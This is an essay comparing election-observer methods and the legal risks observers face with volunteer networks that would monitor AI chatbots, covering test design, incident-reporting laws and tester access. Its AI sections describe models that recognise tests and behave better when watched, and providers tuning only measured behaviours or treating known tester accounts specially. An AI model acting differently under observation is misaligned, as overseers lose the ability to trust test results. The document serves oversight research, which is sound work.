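The evaluation also found signs that cheating changed form. Russian officials carry mobile ballot boxes to hospitals and private homes, where observers can't easily follow. Votes from mobile boxes and absentee ballots favoured United Russia and Putin more strongly at stations with Golos observers than at those without. Officials who felt watched may have moved their cheating to where observers couldn't easily see it. Democracy International calls this kind of statistical detection "a rather inexact science", so the shift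 is a reasonable suspicion rather than a measured effect.

The Moscow experiment is good evidence of large-scale fraud in Moscow, but it doesn't show that observers would have an 11-point effect elsewhere. Observers are probably most effective where people cheat inside the polling station and fear being caught.

### Cheating before election day

A party can also cheat before the observers arrive. Ichino and Schündeln studied registration partly because observers in Ghana had historically concentrated on election day and might have pushed malpractice to an earlier stage. The size of the register also limits ballot stuffing. If a station has 500 registered voters and 400 of them vote, a party can add at most 100 ballots before turnout passes 100%. Registering 100 false names beforehand raises that limit to 200.

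Observers may also move violence from election day to the weeks before it. According to a research summary by GSDRC, a governance information service, the presence of international observers makes violence on election day less likely because politicians don't want to intimidate voters in front of foreigners. But the observers' presence also gives politicians a reason to intimidate voters earlier, when fewer foreigners are there.

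Early manipulation is also harder to prove. The Wilson Quarterly's *Obsolete Observers?* cites Simpser and Donno's argument that outsiders can rarely establish who did what, when and why. Before Ukraine's 2004 presidential election, the authorities cracked down on independent news media and someone poisoned the opposition candidate, Viktor Yushchenko. The United States and the European Union condemned the election only after evidence of falsified votes appeared, which gives governments a reason to cheat early.

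The evidence on whether observers move misconduct to another time is weaker than the evidence on whether they move it to another place. Nobody has randomly assigned observers to whole countries, and governments that plan to cheat may attract more observers.

### What could move in an AI system

An AI provider that knows what volunteers measure can improve that and neglect the rest. Suppose a network publishes how often a chatbot tells people to stop taking a prescribed medicine, but tests it only in English. The provider cuts the failure rate in English from 2% to 0.2%, while the rate in Hindi may still be 2%. This isn't displacement, because Hindi speakers are no worse off than before. It would be displacement if the provider had taken engineers off Hindi to improve the English score, or if the chatbot had become so cautious about medicines that it stopped warning people about dangerous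 combinations.

Nobody needs to intend harm in either case. Party agents in Ghana had to decide to drive their supporters to another registration centre, but an engineer who improves a score may not know that something else has got worse, and nobody will find out unless someone measures it.

Place matters much less for AI than for elections. The same model usually serves everyone, so volunteers in Accra can't push its failures to Kumasi. Failures would instead move between behaviours, languages, products and versions. A provider might fix its chatbot but not the version it sells to software developers, or improve the paid model but not the free one. Because the model is shared, users everywhere also benefit if volunteers in one city expose a fault and the provider corrects it. Election observers only sometimes achieve anything similar, as when a letter to one Afghan polling centre seems to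 have affected a neighbouring one.

Where monitoring takes place would matter again if the provider knew who the volunteers were. The provider could give their accounts a more careful version of the system, just as polling staff can follow the rules only while an observer is in the room.

A model may also behave differently during a test without any decision by the provider. Bengio and colleagues report that models can often recognise a test, and research from 2025 and 2026 suggests that they sometimes behave better when they do. A network that relied on obvious test questions could therefore publish good results for a system that behaves worse with ordinary users.

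Organisers could look for displacement with a version of the two-level design. They might divide 60 test subjects into 12 groups, such as medicines, debt and file deletion, and choose half the groups at random. In those groups, they would announce upcoming tests on some of the subjects. They would secretly test all 60 subjects before and after the announcement. If failures became rarer on the announced subjects but more common on the others in the same groups, and stayed level in groups with no announcement, that would be good evidence of displacement.

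The comparison would be less clean than in Ghana, where registration in one constituency probably had little effect on registration in another 100 km away. Retraining a model on questions about medicines can change its answers about debt, so the groups with no announcement could be affected too. There are also few providers, so a single new model released during the experiment could obscure the effect of the announcements. Repeating the experiment over several releases would help.

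### Secrecy and coverage

Volunteers have to tell a provider that they are watching if they want to deter it, while hiding where they are looking so that they can measure its system accurately. The Afghan researchers announced the photographs but kept the list of centres to themselves, just as the organisers of a parallel vote tabulation announce the count but not the sample. A network could likewise publish its broad subjects and its results but keep its exact prompts, accounts and test dates secret.

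Secrecy would be harder to keep than in an election, because Moscow's organisers had to protect their list only until the polls opened, whereas an AI network would have to keep its secret for years. Providers can search their logs for accounts that ask the same question every morning, so organisers would need to change accounts regularly and write new prompts. They would also need to retire any prompt they publish, since the provider can then train on it.

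Ordinary conversations from a volunteer panel avoid part of this problem. If volunteers export their chats afterwards, nothing in the chats reveals that anyone else will read them. The provider can know that the panel exists, which deters misconduct, without knowing who belongs to it. But volunteers may unconsciously ask different questions once they join, so conversations from before they joined are a useful check.

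In Ghana's competitive constituencies, intimidation could move to many unwatched stations when observers covered half of them, but to few when they covered 80%. A network can't watch 80% of what a chatbot does. Even 20 behaviours in 10 languages, on five products with two versions each, make 2,000 combinations. Testing each combination 149 times, enough to be fairly sure of catching a failure that occurs 2% of the time, would take 298,000 runs.

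The organisers could make this manageable by testing a random 200 of the 2,000 combinations each month, which would take 29,800 runs. Each combination would have a 10% chance of being tested in a given month and a 72% chance of being tested at least once in a year. The average failure rate in the sample would estimate the average for the whole list. A provider that fixed only last month's combinations would gain little, because the next draw would mostly contain others.

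Failures could still move to behaviours that nobody put on the list, and a panel's records are the best protection against that. The records can also show whether an improvement in test results is real. Suppose a panel of 10,000 supplies 200 conversations a week about stopping a medicine. At a failure rate of 2%, the organisers would expect about 40 dangerous replies in ten weeks, and at 0.2% about four. If the failure rate in tests falls from 2% to 0.2% but the panel still finds around 40 dangerous replies, either the provider has fixed only the answers to the kinds of questions testers ask or the model behaves better when it detects a test.

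## What follows when observers confirm or contradict the official account

Finding a gap between a provider's test results and how its system behaves in ordinary use changes nothing unless somebody acts on it. Election observers also depend on others to act, because they can't order a recount or remove a president. Some governments have fallen soon after an independent count contradicted them, while others have ignored the count and stayed in office. In Kenya and Malawi, courts annulled elections even though observers had found the official totals about right.

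### Counts that came before a change of power

In the Philippines in 1986, NAMFREL's tally gave people a strong reason to reject Marcos's claim of victory, but other groups forced him out. Technicians at the official count walked out in protest, part of the army rebelled, and huge crowds shielded the rebels from troops loyal to Marcos. NAMFREL's 500,000 volunteers also did not get results from every polling station, so critics could object that the missing results might have favoured Marcos.

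Chile's Committee for Free Elections avoided this objection in 1988 by using a statistical sample. Brothers and colleagues say its forecast led the ruling junta to concede. But the junta was divided. Before the government admitted defeat, its air force commander, Fernando Matthei, told reporters that the opposition had won. The count probably mattered partly because some generals were willing to accept the result.

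In Peru in 2000, President Alberto Fujimori was seeking a controversial third term and needed more than half the vote to avoid a runoff. A count by the citizen group Transparencia showed that he had fallen short. The authorities delayed their announcement, but called the runoff after public pressure grew. Fujimori's opponent boycotted it as unfair, and Fujimori won. Transparencia's count had helped enforce the runoff rule but did not change who became president. Fujimori lost office that November, after a leaked video showed his intelligence chief bribing a congressman.

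Georgia in 2003 is the clearest case of a count helping to overturn a result. After ISFED's count showed that the opposition had beaten the ruling party, protesters forced President Eduard Shevardnadze to resign within three weeks of the vote. Even there, the opposition was already claiming victory and could bring large crowds onto the streets.

### Counts that calmed a dispute

An independent count can also persuade the losers that they lost. Before Bulgaria's first post-communist election in 1990, the opposition was convinced that only fraud could stop it from winning. When the official figures put the Socialists (the former Communists) ahead, opposition supporters gathered in Sofia grew tense. A nonpartisan citizen group, the Bulgarian Association for Fair Elections and Civil Rights, had run its own count, which convinced them that they had lost fairly, and they went home. The opposition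 already trusted the association, and that trust would have been hard to build after the result was known.

In Zambia in 2021, the official result showed that the sitting president, Edgar Lungu, had lost to Hichilema by about a million votes. CCMG's count confirmed the result, and Lungu conceded. He might have conceded anyway, given the margin.

Most of these success stories come from NDI, which promotes the method and helps groups to use it. Its guide covers only a few of the many elections in which groups have used the method, and we can't know whether the rally in Bulgaria would have turned violent without the count. The stories are good evidence that a count can help, but not of how often it does. WFD's guide is more cautious and lists several ways a count can do harm, such as by lending legitimacy to a flawed election. It isn't entirely independent of NDI either, because NDI thanks its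 author, Vladimir Pran, for help with NDI's own guide.

### Sierra Leone: a contradiction the government survived

According to the official results of Sierra Leone's June 2023 election, President Julius Maada Bio won 56% of the vote and his main rival, Samura Kamara, won about 41% (Daily Maverick, 2023). A candidate needed 55% to win without a runoff. National Election Watch (NEW), a coalition of citizen groups, projected from its sample that no candidate had reached 55%, according to a statement by GNDEM, an international network of citizen observers.

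Other evidence pointed the same way. European Union observers found unexplained differences in the average number of valid votes per polling station between the first and second batches of results. The Carter Center (2023) found that in many districts turnout and the votes for key parties differed between the presidential and parliamentary elections, although both took place on the same day. Some voters fill in only one ballot paper, so a difference between the two elections isn't proof of fraud.

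Publishing the result from every polling station would have been the best way to settle the dispute, because anyone could then have compared the official figures with NEW's records. The Carter Center asked for this four days after the vote. The chief electoral commissioner promised to upload the figures "in due course", but Bio was sworn in for a second term without waiting for them.

Critics attacked the count instead. CDD West Africa, a research organisation, lists the count's accuracy among the main points in dispute, but notes that NEW correctly predicted the presidential result in 2018. NDI says that NEW used the same method in 2018 without controversy, but that its members faced harassment this time. NEW's good record did not protect it once its findings threatened a sitting president. The opposition ended its boycott of parliament in October 2023 in exchange for a review of the electoral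 system, but there was no runoff.

### How to authenticate a tally sheet

Venezuela's electoral council declared President Nicolás Maduro the winner of the July 2024 election. Its second announcement gave him 51.95% of the vote and the opposition's Edmundo González 43.18%, but included no results from individual polling stations. Citizen observers could do little to check the result. According to the Carter Center's *Observation of the 2024 Presidential Election in Venezuela* (2025), the council had limited them to 600 people for 30,026 voting machines.

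The opposition had prepared for this by organising hundreds of thousands of volunteers to collect and scan the tally sheets that its witnesses were entitled to receive at each polling station. It published 24,532 sheets, 81.7% of the total, which showed González with 67.1% of the vote and Maduro with 30.4%.

Party witnesses want their own candidate to win, so their word alone would not have been enough. The sheets are persuasive because outsiders can check them without trusting the people who collected them.

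Venezuelan voters choose a candidate on a touchscreen, check the paper receipt that the machine prints, and drop it into a box. At the end of the day, the machine prints its totals and the signatures of the staff and party witnesses on security paper. The sheet has a QR code that contains the results, a digital signature and a hash. A hash is a number calculated from the vote record, and it changes completely if anyone alters the record.

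The checks on the published sheets answered several separate questions.

To check whether the opposition had copied the figures correctly, the Carter Center compared 100 randomly chosen sheets with the opposition's data and found no discrepancies. With no errors in 100, the true error rate is probably below 3%. The observer group MOE Colombia also made at least 100 comparisons without finding an error, and found that the QR codes matched its database (*Review of tally sheets and electoral documents*, 2024). In its own review, the Associated Press extracted data from 96% of the images, PBS reported.

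**Did the voting machines print the sheets?** The UN Panel of Experts' *Interim Report* (2024) says that a small sample of the sheets had all the security features of the originals, although the panel did not check the vote totals. The Carter Center examined original paper copies and found the same features. The photographs varied in quality, as one would expect from thousands of people using their own phones. After rumours of repeated signatures, MOE Colombia looked at 100 images and found one case of similar signatures, with different identity numbers. None of these checks fully tested the hashes, because that requires electronic records held by the electoral council.

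**Did the printed totals match the votes?** A rigged machine could give every voter a correct receipt and still print a false total. Venezuelan rules therefore require staff to choose about 55% of the ballot boxes after voting ends and count the receipts by hand in front of witnesses. Kronick (2024), in *On the validity of vote counts published by the Venezuelan opposition*, cites a journalist's estimate that staff really open closer to 30%. That is still a strong check. If staff choose boxes at random and someone has rigged only 20 machines, the chance that none of those 20 boxes is opened is

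0.7²⁰ ≈ 0.0008

or less than one in 1,000. Changing the national result would have required rigging thousands of machines.

The opposition did not systematically collect the forms on which staff recorded these hand counts. At Kronick's request, it found several dozen photographs of the forms, and all the legible ones matched the tally sheets, though they aren't a random sample. A stronger point is that the government could easily have exposed a forgery, because it had its own witnesses and kept the official forms. Kronick knew of no credible rival tally sheet.

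**Could the missing sheets have changed the winner?** The opposition had no random sample, and its witnesses may have had more trouble getting sheets in Maduro's strongholds. The Carter Center therefore worked out the worst case. The missing stations had 3,576,544 registered voters. If every one of them had voted for Maduro, he would have had

3,241,461 + 3,576,544 = 6,818,005 votes

The opposition's tally sheets, which cover four-fifths of the country, show 7,156,462 votes for González. The electoral council credited him with only 5,326,104 from nearly the whole country, about 1.8 million fewer, so the two sets of figures can't both be right.

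The council cancelled three planned post-election audits, one of which would have compared the machines' memory with the paper receipts and the central records. Venezuela's Supreme Court confirmed Maduro's victory without publishing how it had checked the material. Although the tally sheets established that González had won, he fled to Spain, and Maduro stayed in power until a US military operation removed him in January 2026. By late October, acting president Delcy Rodríguez had promised elections but set no date, according to MercoPress' *I am the right person* (2026).

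AI providers could make transcripts almost as easy to authenticate. A provider could digitally sign each exported conversation, covering the text, the date, the model version and any saved instructions. Anyone could then confirm that the provider's system had produced the reply and that the user hadn't edited it. A volunteer with a grudge against the company could still supply good evidence, as Venezuela's party witnesses did. The signature wouldn't show whether the reply was typical, and volunteers would depend on the provider to offer signatures.

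### Kenya and Malawi: when the total matches and a court still annuls

In August 2017, Kenya's electoral commission declared that President Uhuru Kenyatta had won 54.3% of the vote. The Elections Observation Group (ELOG) had sampled 1,692 of more than 40,000 polling stations. Based on reports from 98.9% of its observers, it estimated his share at 54.0%, with a margin of error of 1.9 points, according to The Standard. The Supreme Court still annulled the election three weeks after the vote.

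The court and the observers had examined different things. The EU Election Observation Mission notes that the ruling focused on the election's process rather than its result. The commission had announced a winner before it had received every station's results form, some forms lacked signatures or security features, and the commission did not give court-appointed experts full access to its servers.

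ELOG's count was good evidence that Kenyatta led on the forms completed at polling stations, because even the bottom of its range, 52.1%, was well above half. The count couldn't show whether the commission had followed the law afterwards, whether anyone had broken into the servers, or whether every form was valid. It also couldn't rule out small changes to the total, since its margin of error of 1.9 points represented roughly 290,000 votes, though that was far less than Kenyatta's lead of 1.4 million.

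ELOG recognised some of these limits. *IEBC figures match ours* (Mwere, 2017) reports that the group could not say whether the election had been free, fair and credible, and that it wanted an investigation into claims of hacking. But it also announced that it had found no evidence of manipulation (Reuters, *Kenya poll monitors back official election result*, 2017). That may have been literally true, but many people would have taken it as approval of the whole election.

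The EU mission credits the annulment with apparent improvements in how the commission transmitted and checked results in October's repeat election, but says the political environment deteriorated sharply. The opposition leader, Raila Odinga, boycotted the repeat, and Kenyatta won about 98% of the vote with turnout below 40%.

The official results of Malawi's May 2019 presidential election gave President Peter Mutharika 38.6% and Lazarus Chakwera 35.4%, and a count by the Malawi Electoral Support Network was broadly consistent with them. But in February 2020 the Constitutional Court annulled the election because of widespread irregularities, including results forms altered with correction fluid.

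The observers' estimate can match the official total even when forms have been altered. Some alterations may correct honest mistakes, and others may cancel out. A national sample might also miss alterations that shifted the result by a point or two, which matters when the leading candidates are only three points apart. The court did not have to calculate who would have won before deciding that the commission had failed in its duties.

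Chakwera won the new election in June 2020 with about 59% of the vote. This doesn't prove that the 2019 total was false, because the court had ruled that a winner needed more than half the vote, and Saulos Chilima, who had come third in 2019, now supported Chakwera instead of running against him.

Volunteers who confirm an AI provider's published failure rate would be in ELOG's position. Suppose a provider says its chatbot gives dangerous medication advice in 0.2% of relevant conversations, and a volunteer panel finds about the same rate. The panel has checked that figure, but not whether the provider ran the safety tests it promised or hid a serious incident. The network should list what it did not test alongside the result, because the provider will probably quote the finding in its publicity.

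### What to publish, and when

An observer group is under most pressure on election night, when journalists ask for a number and each party hopes for a favourable one. Brothers and colleagues therefore advise groups to decide in advance who will approve the findings and to draft a statement for each likely outcome, including a close race, an official result outside the expected range, and a failure of the group's own count.

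Observers should keep partial results private, even from friends, since the first reports can favour one candidate simply because of where they come from. WFD also warns against publishing running estimates as the data arrive, because people may mistake a change in the estimate for manipulation.

Observers can find it hard to decide whether to publish their own estimate before the official result. An early estimate can discourage officials from altering the total and can inform the public when a lack of results could be dangerous. When Indonesia's official count nearly collapsed in 1999, an independent count supplied the only credible figures for several weeks. But an early estimate that turns out to be wrong could make people doubt an honest result. If the group waits, the declared winner may already be celebrating, and critics can accuse the group of adjusting its figures to match the official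 ones. One compromise is to announce that the estimate is finished but withhold the numbers.

The group also has to state the margin of error, preferably as a range. Even specialists sometimes get the range wrong. NDI's guide gives the range for 49%, plus or minus 1.2 points, as 36.8% to 39.2% instead of 47.8% to 50.2%. A second person should check every figure, because an error like that on election night could start a riot.

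In a close race, the margin on each candidate's share can be misleading. For Kenya's 2022 election, ELOG estimated 50.7% for William Ruto and 48.7% for Odinga, each with a margin of 2.1 points, according to Citizen Digital's *ELOG observer mission says its parallel vote tally matches IEBC figures*. When two candidates share nearly all the votes, one more point for the first means about one fewer for the second. The margin on the gap between them is therefore about twice as large:

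Ruto's lead = 2.0 points, plus or minus about 4.2

The sample was consistent with a win for either man. Montenegro's Center for Democratic Transition faced the same problem in the 2006 independence referendum. Its 200 observers could project by midday that turnout had passed the required 50%, but the result was too close to call. The group said so and asked people to wait for the official count.

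Volunteer networks that monitor AI systems can use most of these rules. Suppose volunteers put 1,000 questions to each of two chatbots and find dangerous answers in 2.0% and 2.6% of cases. If the answers are independent, the margin of error on the 0.6-point difference is about 1.3 points, so the network should report that it found no clear difference. It should also commit before testing to publish whatever it finds.

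Dangerous prompts need different treatment, because publishing the exact wording that makes a chatbot explain how to build a weapon would help anyone who wants to build one. The network could give the provider the details privately and set a date for publishing a version without them. Setting the date at the start stops the provider from delaying publication indefinitely.

### Who can act on a finding about AI

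A losing candidate has lawyers, supporters and an obvious reason to use an observer's findings. People harmed by a chatbot usually have none of these and may not know about one another. Before collecting evidence, a volunteer network therefore has to think about who will act on it.

The provider can act fastest, as OpenAI did when it withdrew its GPT-4o update, but it needs enough detail to reproduce the problem. A provider can also dispute the finding or fix only the published examples. Large customers have more influence than individual users. For example, a hospital that learns its AI note-taker invents drug doses can stop using it or demand a correction before renewing the contract.

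The press can make a problem hard to ignore, and a few well-documented cases are often enough for a story. A regulator may be able to demand the provider's records, which would show how widespread the problem is. A court can order compensation or a change in conduct, but it normally needs a person with a legal claim and evidence that the system contributed to the harm. A panel's failure rate could support such a case, but it would not prove what happened to a particular user.

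### What the law requires companies to report

New laws in the European Union, California and New York require some AI companies to report serious incidents. As of December 2026, their main provisions are as follows:

| Law | Who must report | To whom, and how fast | Can the public report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models with systemic risk | The model's provider | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities, "without undue delay" | There is no general right of complaint to the AI Office about a model, but people can send it information |
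| EU AI Act: high-risk systems | The system's provider | The national market surveillance authority, within 15 days at most; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Yes. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act can complain to the authority |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | The state's Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days; a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Yes, through a channel the office must provide |
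| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | An office in the Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours | Apparently yes, since the amended law follows California's closely |

The laws differ even more in what they count as an incident. The EU's definition of a serious incident covers a death, serious harm to even one person's health, serious damage to property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

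California's "critical safety incident" is much narrower. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by thresholds such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It also covers death or injury caused by stolen model weights or by loss of control over a model. Finally, it covers a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. New York's amended law uses similar definitions.

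### What a volunteer finding could trigger

In the EU, a volunteer's report could start the reporting deadline for a serious incident involving a high-risk system, because the deadline runs from when the provider becomes aware of the incident. A dated report with a full transcript makes it harder for the company to say it didn't know. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models also sets deadlines, from two days for the most serious disruption of infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health. Companies that sign the code should look for incidents in sources such as news reports and social media, and tell users how to report them.

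The EU agreed in 2026 to postpone most of the rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Volunteers can already complain about breaches of other rules. For example, if a panel's records showed that a companion chatbot manipulated lonely users into seriously harmful decisions, the network could argue that the provider had broken the Act's ban on harmful manipulation. The national authority would have to take the complaint into account, but it wouldn't have to open a case.

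For the largest models, a network could also take its evidence to the Act's scientific panel of independent experts, who can formally alert the AI Office to a risk. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model, and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

In California, most of what volunteers are likely to find would not qualify as a critical safety incident. Advice to stop taking blood-pressure tablets, an agent that deletes someone's accounts and a biased loan algorithm can all do real harm, but they normally fall outside the definition. A model that deceives its developer could qualify, but the evidence would usually be in the developer's records. A member of the public who reports an incident may never learn what came of the report, because the state can keep reports confidential and publishes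 only anonymised summaries.

Volunteers might achieve more by checking whether developers keep their promises. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and it forbids them from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. If a developer said its safeguards block detailed help with biological weapons, and trained testers repeatedly got such help, the attorney general would have a specific claim to investigate. The test results wouldn't prove a violation, since safeguards can fail despite honest efforts.

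New York's 72-hour deadline will leave companies less time to respond to a well-documented report. The 72 hours begin only once the developer has good reason to think a critical safety incident has occurred, so an unsupported email probably won't trigger the deadline. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Older laws fit many everyday harms better. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general can act against companies that deceive consumers, and lending laws forbid racial discrimination whether a person or an algorithm makes the decision. Volunteers who found evidence of biased loan refusals would do better to take it to a lending regulator than to California's Office of Emergency Services.

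## Access, legal protection and independence

Volunteers need access to collect evidence they can take to a court or a regulator. An electoral commission decides who may enter a polling station, and an AI company decides who may have an account, so each has some control over the people checking it. Election observers have dealt with this problem for decades, and anyone planning to monitor AI systems can learn from their rules and failures.

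### What citizen groups need from the electoral commission

To run a parallel vote tabulation (PVT), a group needs the election commission to accredit its observers, which permits them to enter polling stations, and to provide the station list early enough for the group to draw a sample. The commission also has to let the observers stay for the count and let the group publish what they find.

Many groups don't get all four. GNDEM's *Global State of Nonpartisan Citizen Election Observers' Rights 2024* (2024) surveyed 66 groups in 53 countries. In the previous five years, 56% had been unable to get important data such as the list of polling stations or the results from each station. Election commissions had refused or revoked the accreditation of ten groups (15%). In 57% of the countries, there was no clear way to appeal.

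Paperwork and fees can also keep observers out. A few weeks before Zambia's 2021 election, the electoral commission began requiring every observer to submit a certified application form in triplicate, or 4,500 forms for a sample of 1,500 stations. CCMG ran its PVT anyway. Zimbabwe charged citizen groups $10 per observer in 2023, or $15,000 for a sample of that size.

Nearly half the countries restrict where observers can go. In 2020 Zanzibar's commission assigned observers to constituencies and colour-coded their badges, so groups could not send observers to a random sample of stations. Some commissions make observers move around all day, so nobody can vouch for any ballot box from opening to count. Others ask for the deployment plan in advance, so officials know which stations will have no observer, and the PVT loses the secrecy it depends on.

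In 60% of the countries, the rules require observers to wait for the official result before releasing their findings.

GNDEM contacted over 300 groups, and 66 took part, none of them from Russia. The survey probably misses some of the worst repression because groups that governments have closed couldn't respond, although groups with a grievance may have been keener to respond.

### A prosecution, a raid and a missing invitation

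Russian police arrested Grigory Melkonyants, the co-chair of Golos, in August 2023, a month before regional elections. Prosecutors charged him with organising the work of an "undesirable" organisation because of Golos's alleged links to a European network of election monitors. The charge concerned those links, so showing that Golos's findings were accurate was no defence. A Moscow court sentenced him to five years in prison in May 2025, and Golos, which had run the Map of Violations, closed that July.

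In Zimbabwe, armed police stormed the data centre of two citizen groups on election night, 23 August 2023. They detained 39 staff and volunteers and confiscated the equipment. A parallel vote tabulation (PVT) is especially vulnerable to such a raid because reports from all over the country arrive at one place within a few hours. Sending a copy of each report to a server abroad would protect the data but not the staff. International missions publicly criticised the raid and pressed for the observers' release through diplomatic channels.

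In Mozambique in 2019, gunmen killed the head of an observer group as he left a training session. After National Election Watch contradicted Sierra Leone's official result in 2023, many of its leaders fled the country. These cases are extreme, but 30% of the groups in GNDEM's survey reported violence, intimidation or harassment in the previous five years.

Winning in court doesn't always protect observers. The European Court of Human Rights ruled that Azerbaijan had violated the rights of a monitoring group whose registration the authorities had cancelled. Azerbaijan detained the group's chairman in April 2024 and was still holding him when GNDEM's report appeared.

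International observers face a simpler obstacle, because a government can decline to invite them. The OSCE had observed 12 US federal elections since 2002. According to ODIHR (2026), its election observation office, the United States did not invite it to the mid-term elections of November 2026, the first such omission in that time. ODIHR considers this a breach of the 1990 Copenhagen Document, in which all OSCE countries promised to invite observers from one another. *White House defends excluding OSCE observers at U.S. midterms* (Heilprin, 2026) reports the White House's reply that Americans can oversee their own elections. Their ability to do so doesn't release the government from its promise. The missing invitation means that voters didn't get an assessment from an organisation with no stake in which party won, but it isn't evidence of fraud.

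### Who pays for observation

Funders can influence observers' work even when the observers falsify nothing. GNDEM found that money sometimes arrives only shortly before an election, forcing groups to adapt their plans, and in some cases their objectives, to donors' last-minute priorities. A grant that arrives a month before the vote can pay for observers on election day but comes too late for the group to check the voter register.

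The US government had long been one of the main funders. It froze most foreign aid in January 2025, and by March it had cancelled 83% of programmes at USAID, its aid agency. NDI relied heavily on US government money and had to close offices and lay off much of its staff. Citizen groups therefore lost technical advice as well as grants. GNDEM's survey had also depended on NDI's staff and on a grant from the National Endowment for Democracy, which Congress funds.

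Large counts still take place. In August 2026, CCMG covered 1,500 polling stations in Zambia. The damage is probably worse for smaller groups and in the years between elections, when observers check voter registers and argue for better laws.

Foreign money also gives governments an excuse to exclude observers. Before Tunisia's presidential election in October 2024, the election commission refused to accredit two established groups, citing "suspicious foreign funding". It was the first Tunisian election since 2011 without nonpartisan citizen observers. A group that refuses foreign money avoids this accusation but may not be able to afford a national sample.

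### Observers who praise bad elections

A government can also invite observers who will approve of the election whatever happens. GNDEM describes fake groups, often aligned with the ruling party, that copy the appearance of real observers and publish reports to contradict them. These groups can also overwhelm the accreditation process or intimidate voters at polling stations.

International observers judged Azerbaijan's 2013 presidential election very differently. ODIHR's observers rated the count as bad or very bad at 58% of the stations where they watched it. Visiting members of the European Parliament and of the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly reported a "free, fair and transparent" process. In 2018, investigators appointed by the Assembly found strong suspicions that some of its members had acted corruptly in Azerbaijan's favour. This finding shows why observers need rules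 about conflicts of interest, though it doesn't prove that anyone paid for the 2013 statement.

Debre and Morgenbesser argue in *Out of the Shadows* (2017) that authoritarian governments use such "shadow" observers to make flawed elections look legitimate. Some evidence suggests this could work. For *Who's There?* (2018), Bush and Prather ran a survey experiment around Tunisia's 2014 elections, in which they told people about observers from different organisations. Mentioning the Arab League's observers raised confidence in the elections the most, because Tunisians considered them relatively capable and unbiased, even though the League has a poor international reputation as an observer. Voters' trust is therefore a poor test of an observer's quality.

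The United Nations and other organisations launched the Declaration of Principles for International Election Observation in 2005 to set standards for foreign missions. Its main safeguards are:

- A mission must not accept money or infrastructure from the government whose election it observes, and should be ready to disclose who does fund it.
- Nobody with a political, economic or other conflict of interest may join.
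- The host country should guarantee access to every stage of the election and the freedom to publish, and should not interfere in the choice of observers.
- An organisation should stay away if people would probably take its presence as approval of a clearly undemocratic election.

Citizen groups adopted a similar declaration in 2012. Both declarations are voluntary, so a friendly mission can ignore the rules or sign up and then break them. Following the advice to stay away can also leave the fake observers as the only ones in the country.

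The same rules would suit a volunteer network that monitors AI. It should refuse money from any provider it tests and from that provider's competitors, publish its list of funders, and require its volunteers to declare whom they work for. The provider should also have no say in choosing the volunteers.

### When a company can close the observer's account

A volunteer who exports her own conversations doesn't need accreditation, and in the EU she has a legal right to a copy of her data. Volunteers who use test accounts are more likely to break a provider's terms. OpenAI's terms, for example, forbid users from extracting output automatically or getting around its safeguards. Asking ChatGPT one question about blood-pressure tablets breaks neither rule, but a program that asks it 10,000 times breaks the first, and a volunteer who tries to get instructions for a weapon may break the second.

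An AI company can enforce its terms without going to court. In 2023 the artist Reid Southen found that the image generator Midjourney could produce near-copies of film scenes. The company banned him after he published his first results, then banned two more accounts he opened to continue his work.

Facebook's action against New York University's Ad Observatory is closer to what a volunteer panel might face. Thousands of people had installed a browser extension that copied the political advertisements Facebook showed them. Facebook told the researchers to stop in October 2020 and disabled their accounts in August 2021. Facebook argued that the extension collected data about people who had not consented, and that a privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required it to act. The FTC replied that the order did not prevent exceptions for good-faith research. Mozilla reviewed the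 extension's code and found that it did not collect users' personal posts or information about their friends. Volunteers could still share advertisements, but the researchers lost access to other Facebook data they had been using.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes two protections. Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue people who test its systems in good faith and responsibly disclose what they find. Under a technical safe harbour, it promises not to suspend their accounts. A university or another independent body could decide who qualifies, or the company could at least offer a fair appeal.

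Volunteers probably need protection from losing their accounts more than protection from lawsuits, since a company rarely has to sue someone whose account it can close. The US Copyright Office took a similar view in 2024, when researchers asked for an exemption from the law against breaking digital locks so that they could test AI systems. It recommended against the exemption, partly because it thought the researchers' problems came from the companies' control over their own platforms.

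If testers registered with the provider, it would know which accounts to treat more carefully. The network could instead deposit its list of test accounts with a university before testing starts. The university would keep the list secret, but if the provider banned one of the accounts, the university would confirm that it belonged to a tester. A fraudster who got caught couldn't claim afterwards to have been testing, because his account wouldn't be on the list.

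### Data access under the Digital Services Act

Since October 2025, the EU's Digital Services Act has given researchers a legal right to apply for non-public data that companies would rather not share. This right covers online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated.

Researchers apply for the data through a national regulator. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can keep the data secure, and publish their results free of charge. The research must concern a systemic risk in the EU, such as a threat to elections or public health. If the application succeeds, the regulator requires the company to provide the data. The company then has 15 days to object that it doesn't have the data, or that handing them over would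 seriously endanger security or trade secrets. If it objects, it must suggest an alternative.

Access rules are looser for data that anyone can see on a platform, and non-profit groups can qualify. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly for obstructing researchers' access to such data.

Conversations with a chatbot aren't public, so a network would need to use the stricter procedure, probably with a university as its partner. The chatbot would also have to be a designated service or part of one. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature in 2025, far above the threshold, but user numbers don't give outsiders access to the logs without designation by the Commission. If the Commission designates the service, a university could in principle ask for a random sample of conversations. Of the data outsiders could demand by law, that sample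 would be the closest equivalent to a list of polling stations.

### Why companies limit access

Companies have some good reasons to restrict access. Most users have never agreed to let a researcher read their conversations. A detailed account of how a company's filters work would also help people who want to get past them.

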